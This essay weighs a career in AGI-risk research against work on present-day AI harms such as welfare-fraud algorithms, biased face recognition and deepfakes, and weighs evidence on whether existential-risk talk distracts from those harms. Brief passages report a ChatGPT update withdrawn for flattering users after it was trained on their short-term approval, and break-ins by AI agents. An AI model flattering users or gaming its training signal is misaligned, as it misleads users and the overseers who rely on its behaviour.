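People often cite the rising number of reported AI incidents as evidence that present-day harms are growing. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 362 incidents for 2025 in the AI Incident Database, up from 233 in 2024. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a larger collection that gathers news reports automatically. In early December 2026, the OECD monitor held about 19,565 incidents and hazards, up from about 17,048 when its newest entry was from mid-September. A hazard is an event in which AI could plausibly have led to harm but did not.

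Some of these entries involve no injury. The newest one in September was a simulation in which AI agents developed their own shorthand, and the newest in December was a lawsuit over the use of a product database to train ChatGPT. The monitor can also count an event twice. OECD's *Grok AI Generates Millions of Harmful Deepfake Images* (2026) and OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) are separate entries from the same day about the same images. The second entry's automatic summary describes all 3 million images as non-consensual, which the CCDH had not established.

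Editors' choices also affect the totals. The AI Incident Database added 148 entries between May and July 2026, compared with 108 between November and January, but Atherton warns against reading clusters of incidents as frequencies. After noticing reports of fake videos around Kosovo's election, he searched back through the local press, which produced a cluster of Kosovan incidents.

The same counts also miss many harms. Both collections usually include a harm only after a newspaper has reported it, and Stanford HAI notes that the AI Incident Database favours English-language media and prominent cases. Families who don't know that an algorithm selected them can't tell a reporter about it. The Dutch scandal became public only in 2018, so a count made in 2015 would have missed it. Entries also differ in scale. A pupil in Texas who reportedly posted one fake picture of a classmate counts as one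 incident, and so does an episode with 3 million images. Joseph would learn more from the share of a welfare office's accusations that are overturned on appeal.

### Evidence that audits work

This would matter little in choosing a career if work on present-day harms achieved nothing. The best evidence that such work can succeed is *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru's audit of gender-guessing software. They tested three companies' products on 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, grouped by gender and skin type. The products misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women.

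Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018, a little over a year after the original measurements, and published the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). They added two companies that the first audit had not named.

| Company | Error for darker-skinned women, first audit | Error for darker-skinned women, follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
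| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% |

All three companies in the first audit had improved a lot, and all three did better than Amazon and Kairos, which it hadn't covered. This comparison is about as close as the field has come to measuring the counterfactual impact of an audit. It wasn't a controlled experiment, so Amazon and Kairos might have been behind anyway, and the companies may have improved more on these kinds of photograph than on others. Still, a handful of researchers with a small budget very probably caused several large companies to fix a serious fault within about a year.

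Later tests were less encouraging. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology examined 189 algorithms for a different task, face recognition, in which software decides whether two photographs show the same person. Many wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones, though some of the most accurate algorithms showed little difference. In 2025 Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested software that police used to search a national database. At one setting, the false match rate was 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The government said it had bought a replacement without this bias.

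Researchers have repeatedly shown that the fault can be fixed, but police forces were still using software that had it. Better software is also only part of the solution. Atherton's list includes two Americans whom police reportedly arrested by mistake after facial recognition searches. Even with the same software, more careful officers could have prevented both arrests.

Work on present-day AI harms has had results. New York authorities shut down twelve deepfake pornography sites in September 2026, according to the OECD monitor. Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, obtained the training data, model file and code of a European city's welfare fraud detection system after two years of work.

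### Costs that outlast the injury

The cases involve four kinds of harm: direct injury, an unequal burden on people with little power, practices that become hard to reverse, and damage to work on AGI risk itself. Debt, humiliation and the loss of a child are direct injuries, and they are bad whoever suffers them.

It is a further wrong when such harms fall mostly on people who are badly placed to resist them. A demand for €1,500 a month is an expensive nuisance for a family with savings and a lawyer, but it is ruinous for a family that needed childcare benefit to keep a job. Fortune (2024) reports that Denmark, like the Netherlands, used a welfare algorithm based partly on nationality. It was meant to find people who had secretly moved abroad, and 90% of the cases it opened turned out not to be fraud. That figure alone doesn't prove discrimination, since random checks might find even less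 fraud. But most of the people under suspicion were innocent, and the state had selected them partly by nationality.

Bad practices can also become entrenched. The Dutch tax office should have deleted its records of second nationalities in 2014, but it still held them for 1.4 million people in May 2018, according to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020). The parliamentary inquiry found that legislators had left some errors in the law for almost two decades, and warned that the same thing "could happen again tomorrow". Some damage can't be undone. By early 2024, 722 families had asked for help in reuniting with their children, but the children were back home in only 23 cases.

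Algorithms make this worse. If an office mostly investigates the people its model selects, it mostly finds mistakes among those people, and a model that learns from the results will select more people like them. The longer the model runs, the more the office's records seem to justify its bias.

### Small harms and existential risk

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues that harms of this sort could even contribute to an existential catastrophe. She contrasts two hypotheses about how one might happen. The decisive hypothesis is that it would be a sudden, large-scale event, such as a superintelligent system taking over. The accumulative hypothesis is that many smaller disruptions would gradually weaken society until some trigger caused a collapse from which it couldn't recover. She compares this to climate change, where individually minor emissions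 add up to a major effect.

An invented example shows how a threshold could produce this result. Suppose a society can survive any shock smaller than 10. Deepfakes make people doubt all evidence, surveillance makes them distrust their government, insecure devices expose them to attack, and automation destabilises the economy. If each of these lowers the threshold by 1, a shock of 7 now destroys the society. Kasirzadeh adds that the disruptions can amplify each other, so together they may lower the threshold by more than 4.

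In her own scenario, set in 2040, a cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. AI has already made markets unstable, and they collapse. People who have learned to distrust every source can't agree on what is happening, and regional conflicts grow into wars. She acknowledges that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out, but argues that the modern world is far more connected, as COVID-19 showed.

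COVID-19 is good evidence that a shock can spread everywhere within weeks, but most economies recovered, so it does little to show that the damage would be permanent. The scenario also depends heavily on an enormous cyberattack, which many people in Hanna's field already work to prevent, and it is hard to say how much wrongful welfare decisions would add to the danger. Kasirzadeh gives no probability and accepts that not all social harms have existential implications. She describes a possible route to catastrophe but doesn't show that it is likely. Critics commonly make the same complaint about the decisive route.

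Kasirzadeh's distinction still changes the argument from scale. If the accumulative hypothesis has even a modest chance of being right, Hanna can't assume that the 8.2 billion lives in her calculation count only in favor of AGI risk work, since some audits and some work on deepfakes would lower existential risk too. But Joseph would then face the same difficulty as Hanna, because nobody has measured how much his work lowers that risk. Kasirzadeh recommends that research give both routes equal attention. That recommendation is for the whole field, which could follow it whichever kind of work Hanna chose.

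### What safety research loses

Hanna's research would suffer more directly if nobody studied deployed systems. The Dutch officials, for example, had to supervise a system they could not check. They saw a score without the reasons for it, and they had a financial incentive to accept it. A laboratory experiment where volunteers look for planted errors would probably leave out that incentive, because researchers rarely give volunteers a reason to want the wrong answer.

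Deployed chatbots also provide evidence. In late April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that it called "overly supportive but disingenuous", as Lawdragon (2026) recounts. It later said it had relied too heavily on users' short-term approval when training the model. Amodei and his colleagues had warned about this kind of scoring loophole in 2016. OpenAI's pre-release tests did not stop it, and real users exposed it. Stanford HAI notes that most AI safety frameworks leave out harms that arise from a user's continuing relationship with a chatbot. Researchers who ignore those harms may also miss how a more capable system could influence the people supervising it.

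Public trust could also suffer. When the Dutch inquiry reported, its chair said, "a government that does not see people loses trust". People who have watched officials fail to correct a benefits algorithm have some reason to doubt official promises to control far more capable systems. They might instead demand stricter rules for all AI, which would help Hanna. No study cited here measures which reaction is more common, so the loss of trust is a weaker argument than the loss of evidence.

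### From the costs to a verdict on one career

These harms are serious, but to conclude from them that Hanna has chosen badly, a critic also has to show that she would have reduced them and that nobody else would have done so in her place.

Suppose Joseph's office has one vacancy, and Hanna would spare 20 families a year from false accusations if she filled it. If the runner-up would spare 18, then two more families a year will be falsely accused if she works on AGI risk instead. If there is no other suitable applicant, 20 more will be. If the welfare office ignores every report it receives, as the Dutch authorities ignored their critics, her choice will make no difference to the number. The harm done to welfare claimants could be equally great in all three cases, so no one can tell from its size how much of it Hanna could have prevented.

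In the three documented cases, how much one more person could have helped depended on their position and backing. An extra auditor could have helped Dutch parents only with the support of a court, a minister or a newspaper. At xAI, one employee with the authority to delay a feature might have made an enormous difference, while an outside researcher could have done little before the release. Hanna's skills might be most useful at OpenAI, if she could get a job there working on safeguards that fail in long conversations. That job would address a present-day harm and teach her something about supervising AI.

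Critics have a good answer to this. Many people can each have an excuse for doing something else and together leave a field short of workers. Suppose 100 towns each need an auditor and can pay for one, but only 40 posts are filled. Sixty qualified people took other jobs, each believing that somebody else would apply. Each person's excuse may sound reasonable, but it was false, because the posts are still empty. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that people should ask whether their act belongs to a set of acts that together harm others, even if its own effect is too small to notice. Kasirzadeh's comparison with emissions has the same structure.

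This answer is strongest where posts stay empty for lack of applicants, and much weaker where money is the limit. If the towns can pay for only 40 auditors, sixty more applicants would not produce sixty more audits. The answer also applies to far more people than those who work on AGI risk. Hanna's old colleagues at the payments company left the posts empty too, and there are many more engineers like them than safety researchers. A critic who accuses only Hanna needs a further reason. One could be that her cause crowds out others. *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats* (Mills, 2026) quotes the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick as fearing this. Another could be that she owes the victims something her colleagues do not.

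The same argument applies to AGI risk, which nobody would work on if everyone in Joseph's field assumed that somebody else would. If the roughly 1,100 people whom McAleese counted in AI safety all became auditors, the sixty towns would have about eighteen each and Hanna's field would have nobody. Critics can reply that they need only sixty of the 1,100, whose absence would make little difference to AI safety. But the number of empty posts doesn't show which sixty people should fill them, or why they should come from AI safety rather than from the payments company.

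## Whether attention to AGI risk takes attention from present-day harms

Many people say that attention to AGI risk makes the public forget about welfare claimants. If they are right, Hanna's field harms claimants in a way that her old colleagues at the payments company don't. Those colleagues aren't filling audit posts either, but nobody says that payments software makes the public forget about claimants.

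Joy Buolamwini, who carried out the *Gender Shades* audit with Timnit Gebru, made the most testable version of the charge in October 2023, when she wrote that treating hypothetical existential harms as more important than existing ones "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". Gebru made a broader complaint to CNN in late 2026. According to Fakti.bg's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue*, she thinks talk of future autonomous machines and geopolitical rivalry leaves discrimination, opaque decisions and the power of a few companies in the background. She also fears that treating AI purely as a matter of national security will move decisions about it out of public debate.

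Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor, thinks people obviously should worry about an apocalypse. But he told Mills that if panic about AI centers on the idea that AI will kill everyone, people won't be able to talk about anything else. He would like governments to encourage companies to use AI to help workers instead of replacing them, and he sees little discussion of how to do that.

*The Other AIs*, an opinion piece in The Contrarian, argues that the more people discuss what AI might one day decide to do, the less they discuss what its makers are choosing to do now. To explain this distraction, it borrows the writer Dan Davies's term "accountability sink", meaning something that lets people pass on blame until nobody is held responsible.

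Together, these complaints make a reasonable argument. Newspapers have limited front-page space and legislatures have limited sitting days. Extinction is more dramatic than a letter about childcare benefit, so it tends to get more attention when the two compete. AI companies have a reason to encourage this, because rules for systems that don't exist yet cost them less than rules for the products they sell. The argument doesn't assume that anyone is insincere about AGI risk.

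Attention is limited, but that doesn't prove that AGI risk takes it from present-day harms. A legislator who spends an hour on AGI might otherwise have spent it on tax reform, not welfare algorithms. Trends make up much of the evidence on both sides, and they can't settle the question alone either. Newspaper coverage of AI discrimination could double after a warning about extinction and still be lower than it would have been without the warning.

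### The argument premise by premise

Swoboda and colleagues have written the most careful reconstruction of the distraction claim. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter, so he has an interest in the answer. Their version has two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk from AI has four effects:

- it increases hype about AI and investment in it
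- it lets technology executives dominate debates about AI policy while they argue for regulating themselves
- it lets AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks
- it leads politicians to concentrate their legislation on future AI

The second premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from the harms that AI causes today. The conclusion follows from the two premises, so anyone who rejects it must reject at least one of them. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it is real, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

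They accept that investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2bn in 2023. But they think ChatGPT explains this better, since its success could have caused both the investment and the worry. More investment could also pay for work on both kinds of harm. They also point out that executives were powerful before anyone asked them about extinction, and that those in the tobacco and energy industries usually played down the dangers of their products.

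Their evidence on the third effect is weaker. They mention that Google's chief executive called biased images from its Gemini model "unacceptable" in 2024 and took the feature offline, and that OpenAI whistleblowers complained that the company's employment agreements stopped them from warning regulators about safety. The first example shows that a company will respond to an embarrassing failure, and the second that a company may prefer silence to any discussion of risk. Neither is much evidence of what companies emphasise when they testify to a legislature. Swoboda and colleagues concede that companies could cause some distraction by talking only about abstract future systems and playing down current harms.

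On the fourth effect, they cite California, where in 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills against deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models. He said the vetoed bill overlooked smaller, specialised systems, which could do as much damage. Talk of extinction does not seem to have distracted him from present-day harms, although he is only one governor.

Swoboda and colleagues also reject the second premise, because attention to one danger can increase attention to another. They allow that there may be some trade-offs. For example, someone worried about today's models might fund the removal of biased and toxic material from training data, which someone worried about extinction could regard as useless. They conclude that the claims behind the distraction argument are "largely unsupported". That seems fair to the argument they reconstruct, but Buolamwini's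 argument requires much less than their two premises. If a legislative committee held one hearing on superintelligence in place of one on wrongful benefit decisions, she would be right about that committee, regardless of what had happened to investment.

Public concern, news coverage, money and law therefore each need separate evidence. A warning about extinction could leave the public as worried as ever about discrimination and still keep Joseph from getting a hearing in parliament.

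### Public concern

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that directly tested the effect on public concern. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance so that they couldn't choose them to fit the results. The experiments ran in 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in Study 1, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in Study 2, and 4,800 Americans in Study 3.

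One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as an existential threat. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style the same, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the New York Times. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

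The table shows how the existential headlines changed people's ratings of immediate harms, compared with the control group. A positive number means more concern. The P value is the chance of seeing an effect at least that large if the headlines had none. The adjusted value allows for the number of tests, since Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses, and testing that many will turn up some apparent effects by luck.

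| What people rated about immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Their likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Their likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Their impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
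| Their impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven changes are in the opposite direction to what the distraction claim predicts, though only the first is statistically clear. The exception is in Study 2, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower. The adjusted p-value is 0.051, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. If Hoes and Gilardi had stopped after Study 2, this result would have looked like moderate support for the distraction claim.

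Study 3 didn't replicate the 0.42-point fall found in Study 2. It was also the better test, because it had more participants and each of them rated every statement instead of one picked at random. Based on its published P value, the true effect in Study 3 probably lies between −0.2 and +0.4, a range that excludes a fall of 0.42. The plain average of the two results is about −0.15 on a ten-point scale. Half the participants in Study 2 were British and none in Study 3 were, which might explain the different results if the headlines affected Britons differently, but there is no obvious reason why they would.

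Participants were also more concerned about immediate harms than existential ones to begin with, and reading about extinction did not reverse this. They thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms and that these harms were more likely, but they rated the impact of both kinds about equally.

Still, the paper's title claims more than its results support. The text more cautiously reports no consistent evidence of distraction. Participants read five headlines once, and people who have heard about extinction every week for three years may react differently. Even belief that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, the subject of the headlines, rose by only about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. Any side effect on other beliefs would probably be smaller, and so hard to detect.

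Participants could also rate both kinds of harm nine out of ten, without ranking one above the other. The experiment did not test editors, funders or legislators, who have to choose between them. An editor, for example, can put only one story at the top of the front page.

Arvind Narayanan responded to the paper by saying publicly that he had been wrong to accept the distraction argument, and that he had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He distinguishes distraction in individual opinions, which the experiment measured, from distraction among the coalitions that lobby for policy. He doesn't think the second kind has happened either, and says the AI safety and AI ethics coalitions have often benefited from each other, even though they are generally reluctant to work together.

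### What people search for

Swoboda and colleagues take much of their empirical evidence from a 2023 analysis by Grunewald. Grunewald works in AI governance and describes himself as closer to the side that worries about AGI. He asked whether the surge of interest in existential risk that spring had reduced interest in present-day harms, and he answered partly with data on Google searches from January 2022 onwards.

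The release of a product such as GPT-4, in March 2023, makes people search for everything to do with AI, so he could not simply compare the two. He assumed that general interest in AI affects interest in both existential risk and present-day harms, and removed that shared influence. He then treated the remaining connection as the effect of interest in existential risk on interest in present-day harms. The results are in standard deviations, which measure how much searches for a topic normally vary.

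| Search topic | Estimated effect of one standard deviation more interest in existential risk | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Emily Bender | +0.4 | 0.20 to 0.59 |
| Algorithmic Justice League, founded by Buolamwini | +0.3 | 0.06 to 0.49 |
| Algorithmic bias | +0.2 | −0.03 to 0.39 |
| Timnit Gebru | +0.2 | −0.04 to 0.37 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 | −0.24 to −0.02 |
| Copyright | −0.3 | −0.44 to −0.10 |

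Grunewald examined fourteen topics and found no effect distinguishable from zero for ten of them, including two in this table. Of the other four, two rose and two fell. He names copyright as the possible exception to his conclusion that existential risk was not a distraction, but in his figures "AI ethics" also fell slightly. Even so, by the end of the period, searches for copyright were 1.3 standard deviations above their earlier level, and searches for AI ethics were 1.0 above.

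The model assumes that nothing else affects both kinds of search, but many things could. For example, when a newspaper interviews Bender about why she rejects the extinction warnings, some readers will look up Bender and others will look up extinction. The model would then wrongly show interest in existential risk increasing interest in her. Grunewald says that the model is not accurate and that the evidence is weak. He also found that people known for work on present-day harms gained Twitter followers at least as fast during and after that spring as before, but people can follow them without doing anything to help those harmed, such as welfare claimants.

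### News coverage

News coverage may be the best evidence for the distraction claim. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that the break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026 got only a few headlines. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic that September, with its prediction of extinction, got vastly more coverage, even though the break-ins had actually happened.

Narayanan and Kapoor explain the difference by how people rank problems. Many Americans tell pollsters they are concerned about AI, but only about half a percent name AI or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. Reports of hacking appear every day, and these break-ins did no known harm to ordinary people, but extinction frightens even people with no interest in AI. They add that people in AI safety were already anxious about the break-ins and eager to talk to journalists once a newsworthy event gave them the chance.

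This shows that extinction makes a better story, but not that it took coverage away from another one. The companies disclosed the break-ins in July, weeks before Coxon resigned, so his resignation can't explain why newspapers gave the break-ins so little space at first. The break-ins also don't represent the harms Joseph studies well. Many of the people who wanted more coverage of the break-ins were in Hanna's field.

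A better test would be to count stories about wrongful benefit decisions, deepfakes and similar harms before and after 8 September 2026. If such stories fell from 40 a month to 25 while coverage of subjects unrelated to AI held steady, Joseph would have a real grievance, and a stronger one if the fall was largest in the newspapers that wrote most about Coxon. Narayanan and Kapoor instead compared how much attention two AI stories received.

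Bender worries more about whom journalists treat as experts than about which subjects they cover. In Prospect, she objects that the coverage after Coxon's resignation either ignored critical voices or put them in a "sceptics box". The article contrasts this with the BBC's interview of Geoffrey Hinton, where the presenter's only reply to his view of the risk was "Wow. Oh my god." If Bender is right, people who study discrimination could lose the chance to say what AI's main problems are, even if a newspaper printed as many stories about AI as before and mentioned discrimination in most of them. One interview is weak evidence of such a pattern, and a count of stories wouldn't show it, so testing her claim would require counting who is quoted and how early in each article.

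Present-day harms can also dominate the news. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) looked at search trends after the launch of ChatGPT. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low, even after the statement on extinction and the Bletchley Park summit in 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when they rose as the press reported suicides linked to chatbots, including Adam Raine's. Trippenbach and colleagues warn that search data are volatile and a limited guide to what the public cares about.

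### Money

Funding for AGI risk has grown much faster than foundation funding for present-day harms. This supports the distraction claim only if some of that money would otherwise have been available to people like Joseph.

Grunewald looked for signs of this in grants from the Ford and MacArthur foundations, two of the main funders of AI ethics. In 2021 Ford gave Gebru's institute, DAIR, $1m for three years, or about $330,000 a year. In August 2023, after that spring's warnings about extinction, Ford gave DAIR $1.1m for two years, or $550,000 a year. Ford's grants to the Algorithmic Justice League went from $570,000 over five years to $1.33m over three, almost four times as much per year. Grunewald points out that foundations can take many months to decide on a grant, so these figures are evidence against an immediate collapse in funding but not against a slow decline.

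A slow decline would probably have begun to show after three years, but in 2025 ten foundations promised $500m to the Humanity AI coalition, whose work includes present-day harms. They might have promised more if nobody had mentioned extinction, or less, because some of them may have wanted an alternative to the way AI safety funders talk about AI. Their announcements don't show which.

What donors would have funded instead also matters. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety, also gives large sums to global health and farm animal welfare. If it stopped funding Hanna's field, the money would more likely go to malaria nets or campaigns against battery cages than to audits of welfare offices. The people who lose most from its AI safety grants might then be children at risk of malaria, whom neither Hanna nor Joseph works for. But if a foundation funds both AI safety and AI ethics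 from one fixed budget, each grant to Hanna could mean one fewer for Joseph.

Skilled workers could be harder to replace than grants. A graduate who reads about Coxon may join Hanna when she would otherwise have joined Joseph. AI safety organisations could find out how common this is by asking new staff what job they would have taken instead. Joseph has lost little if most of them name a payments company or a bank, but his complaint is much stronger if a third name a digital rights group.

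### Law

Legislative time is the scarcest of these resources, and legislators rely on a small staff to tell them which problems deserve it. So people took notice when Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was paying for AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies through a nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics feared that the funding would draw Washington's attention to speculative catastrophes and away from the harms AI was already causing.

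It is reasonable to worry that fellows supported by AI safety funders draw policymakers' attention away from present-day harms. An adviser who decides which memo a senator reads can influence policy without persuading any voters, and a survey of the public wouldn't detect it. But knowing who pays an adviser doesn't tell us what she advised, and a fellow supported by an AI safety funder may still spend her week on a deepfake bill. To show displacement, researchers would have to find an office that dropped or postponed work on present-day harms after a fellow arrived, and compare it with similar offices that had no fellow.

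Grunewald's evidence from Congress is no more decisive. Between June and November 2023, members introduced bills on content liability, privacy, workers' rights, electoral interference and deepfakes. But any member can introduce a bill, and most bills never become law.

The international agenda gives critics a better example. At its November 2023 AI Safety Summit, the British government devoted three of the four discussions of risk to subjects related to existential risk, and one to democracy, human rights, fairness and equality. The organisers said that existing international processes and national governments were better placed to deal with present-day harms. Swoboda and colleagues defend this by comparing it to a climate summit, which concentrates on global warming and leaves habitat loss to others. The comparison is fair as long as the other bodies do address present-day harms, which claimants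 may doubt when their own government is making the wrongful decisions.

Grunewald relies heavily on President Biden's executive order on AI, as do Swoboda and colleagues. Biden signed it on 30 October 2023, when interest in extinction risk was still high. The order dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as dangerous future systems, and Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". It shows that officials who were hearing a lot about extinction could still write a policy that covered both present harms and future risks. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. That removed its provisions on catastrophic risk along with those on discrimination, so people in both fields lost from a change of government that neither had caused.

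Later American laws also cover both present-day harms and catastrophic risks. In April 2025 Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a victim's request. That autumn California adopted two laws about two weeks apart. SB 53 requires developers of the most powerful models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. SB 243 requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts.

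In 2025, the same California legislature and governor enacted one law that addressed Hanna's concerns and another for people in Adam Raine's position. This is evidence against the view that attention to extinction risk uses up a fixed supply of legislative attention, because California is where a shortage should have been visible. Critics could still say that SB 243 would have been stricter if SB 53 had not taken up lobbyists' and legislators' time. That is possible, but they would need evidence from the drafting of the two bills.

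Neither law does much for Joseph's families, and the legislative record on the harm he studies is worse. In August 2025 Colorado's legislature postponed a law against discrimination by automated systems in important decisions from February to June 2026. The law covered almost exactly the harm Joseph studies. The pressure for delay came mainly from businesses and officials worried about the cost of complying. Their case didn't depend on superintelligence, so the delay isn't clear evidence that AGI risk drew attention away from present-day harms.

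It is too early to judge the 2026 wave of alarm by the laws it produces. The Contrarian, which says that the industry profits from talk of extinction, still calls it good news that more lawmakers are seriously discussing regulation. It mentions a bipartisan AI safety bill that has stalled in Washington and a recent increase in activity in states and cities. It would be worth checking in a year or two how many of the resulting laws apply to systems already in use, because a law that applies only above some level of capability would not cover the welfare office's algorithm.

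### Whether the worries reinforce each other

Some people think attention to AGI risk increases concern about present-day harms. A person who learns that AI might escape human control may become more suspicious of AI in general, including the program that screens her job application. In the clearest result in Hoes and Gilardi's table, from Study 1, headlines about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing immediate harms. The effect was weaker and no longer statistically clear in Study 3, so it is little more than a hint.

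Attention to present-day harms could also increase attention to AGI risk. Trippenbach and colleagues, who address their readers as fellow members of the AI safety community, argue that people who want action on extinction risk should talk about other topics. In October 2025 they tested 18 short messages, three for each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each participant answered 15 questions, each of which showed four randomly chosen messages and asked which was the most compelling and which was the least. Because participants can't call every message compelling, this method separates messages that would all score well on an ordinary rating scale.

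Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Existential risk came last overall. It was the worst or second-worst theme for most demographic groups, and even among people aged 18 to 24 it came fourth out of six. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death and find it hard to connect an unprecedented disaster with their own lives. They acknowledge that these explanations draw on psychological research from other fields and that they have not tested them for AI.

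The test included only three messages about extinction, a small sample of what a campaigner could write. One badly received line about an AI therapist lowered the result for the whole mental health theme, so a single poor choice can matter a lot. The method also ranks messages only against each other, so the winner might still not persuade anyone to sign a petition. The test took place almost a year before Coxon resigned, and opinion may have changed since.

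If the ranking is roughly right, it weakens the simplest form of the distraction claim. Extinction moves people less than jobs or children do, so it is unlikely to crowd those subjects out of public campaigning. It could still crowd them out among officials, donors and journalists, who may find extinction more interesting than the public does.

Trippenbach and colleagues hope that pressure over jobs and chatbot suicides will lead to safety testing before release, independent audits, liability and whistleblower protection, all of which could later help prevent catastrophe. They compare this to the way separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy grew into a single environmental movement. They also say the pressure may not produce these measures, because politicians could stop at age limits for chatbots or a symbolic ban, which would calm the public without giving any regulator new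 powers. The strategy also carries a risk for Joseph, because a campaigner who takes up wrongful benefit decisions mainly as a route to rules on AGI may lose interest as soon as another subject serves that goal better.

### What is left of the distraction claim

The evidence is strongest against the claim that attention to AGI risk makes the public less concerned about present-day harms. Study 3 found that reading a few headlines about extinction does not make people substantially less worried about those harms. The effect of years of exposure is unknown.

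The claim that attention to AGI risk takes money from work on present-day harms lacks support. Funding for both has grown, and critics have yet to identify a donor who moved a substantial sum from one to the other. The claim that it hinders legislation on present-day harms also lacks support, at least in the United States, where recent laws address both and the known setbacks have other explanations. A few well-documented cases would be enough to change this, and congressional offices that took on fellows in 2023 would be a sensible place to look for them.

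Critics have their most plausible case on news coverage, the choice of experts and officials' time, but whether AGI risk diverts these from present-day harms remains largely untested. This gap in the evidence favours neither side. The opposite complaint, that talk of bias makes politicians unwilling to listen to warnings about AGI, is no better supported. Hoes and Gilardi's distraction test covers only how headlines about existential risk affect concern about immediate harms.

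Even if the distraction claim were true of newspapers, it would apply much more to some people in AI safety than to others. Coxon's posts reached a huge audience. A paper by Hanna on how to supervise an AI system might reach a few hundred specialists, and it would not keep a story about welfare claimants off any front page. If she starts giving interviews, she will have more influence on what the public hears, and she can mention Joseph's reports in some of them.

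## Whether a person may leave present-day harms to others

Even if Hanna's research takes nothing away from welfare claimants, she could still owe them her help. If she does owe it, her career is impermissible, however reasonable it seems to her.

### Room to choose

Most philosophers who believe in a duty to help others think it leaves people a good deal of freedom. The classic source is Immanuel Kant's *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797). Some duties, such as repaying a debt, require a specific act, but the duty to help requires only that a person make other people's happiness one of her aims. No rule fixes whom she must help or how much. Kant thought this latitude lets people limit one duty by another, as when someone does less for strangers because she is looking after her parents, but does not let them make exceptions whenever they like. Hanna fits his description well because she does less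 for claimants in order to protect people from AGI. Joseph fits it too, and neither of them has to calculate anything before making that choice.

Samuel Scheffler gave a different defence of this freedom in *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982). He was replying to the view that people must always do whatever has the best results, which would leave them no room for projects of their own. He proposed a prerogative to give one's own interests and projects extra weight. Roughly, if *c* is what a person would lose by doing the best thing, *g* is what others would gain and *M* is the extra weight, she may decline as long as

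*M* × *c* > *g*

Scheffler does not fix *M*. Suppose it is 100, and that giving up his audits for AGI research would be a tenth as bad for Joseph as losing his life. He may then keep his job unless switching would save ten or more lives. This means he may stay on the pessimistic estimate of 0.8 expected lives per career, but not on the favourable estimate of 820. On the favourable estimate, the surgeon and Hanna's old colleagues must also switch if they could do the work. Theron Pummer, in *Whether and Where to Give* (2016), notes that Scheffler's view requires any sacrifice, however large, if it does enough good. So the prerogative permits ordinary careers only while the stakes are moderate. If counting future generations raises the estimate to ten million lives per worker, hardly anyone may do anything else. I suspect most readers would doubt that estimate before they accepted this conclusion.

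### The child in the pond

Peter Singer (1972) made the best-known attack on this freedom in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, written while refugees from East Bengal were starving. If a person passes a shallow pond where a child is drowning, she ought to wade in, even though it will ruin her clothes. From this, Singer derives the general principle that people ought to prevent something bad if they can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance. The principle applies however far away the victim is, and even if other people could help instead.

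Hanna's critics could use that last point against her, since she is leaving the claimants to somebody else. A bystander can't excuse herself by pointing to other bystanders who are also doing nothing. Singer considers another excuse, that if everyone gave £5 there would be enough for all the food and shelter the refugees need, so nobody owes more than £5. He answers that nobody owes more only if everyone else does give £5, and they won't. But he accepts that someone who knows others have already given enough owes less. Hanna may therefore leave claimants to Joseph's profession as far as that profession is coping. She can't assume it is coping if qualified people have left posts empty.

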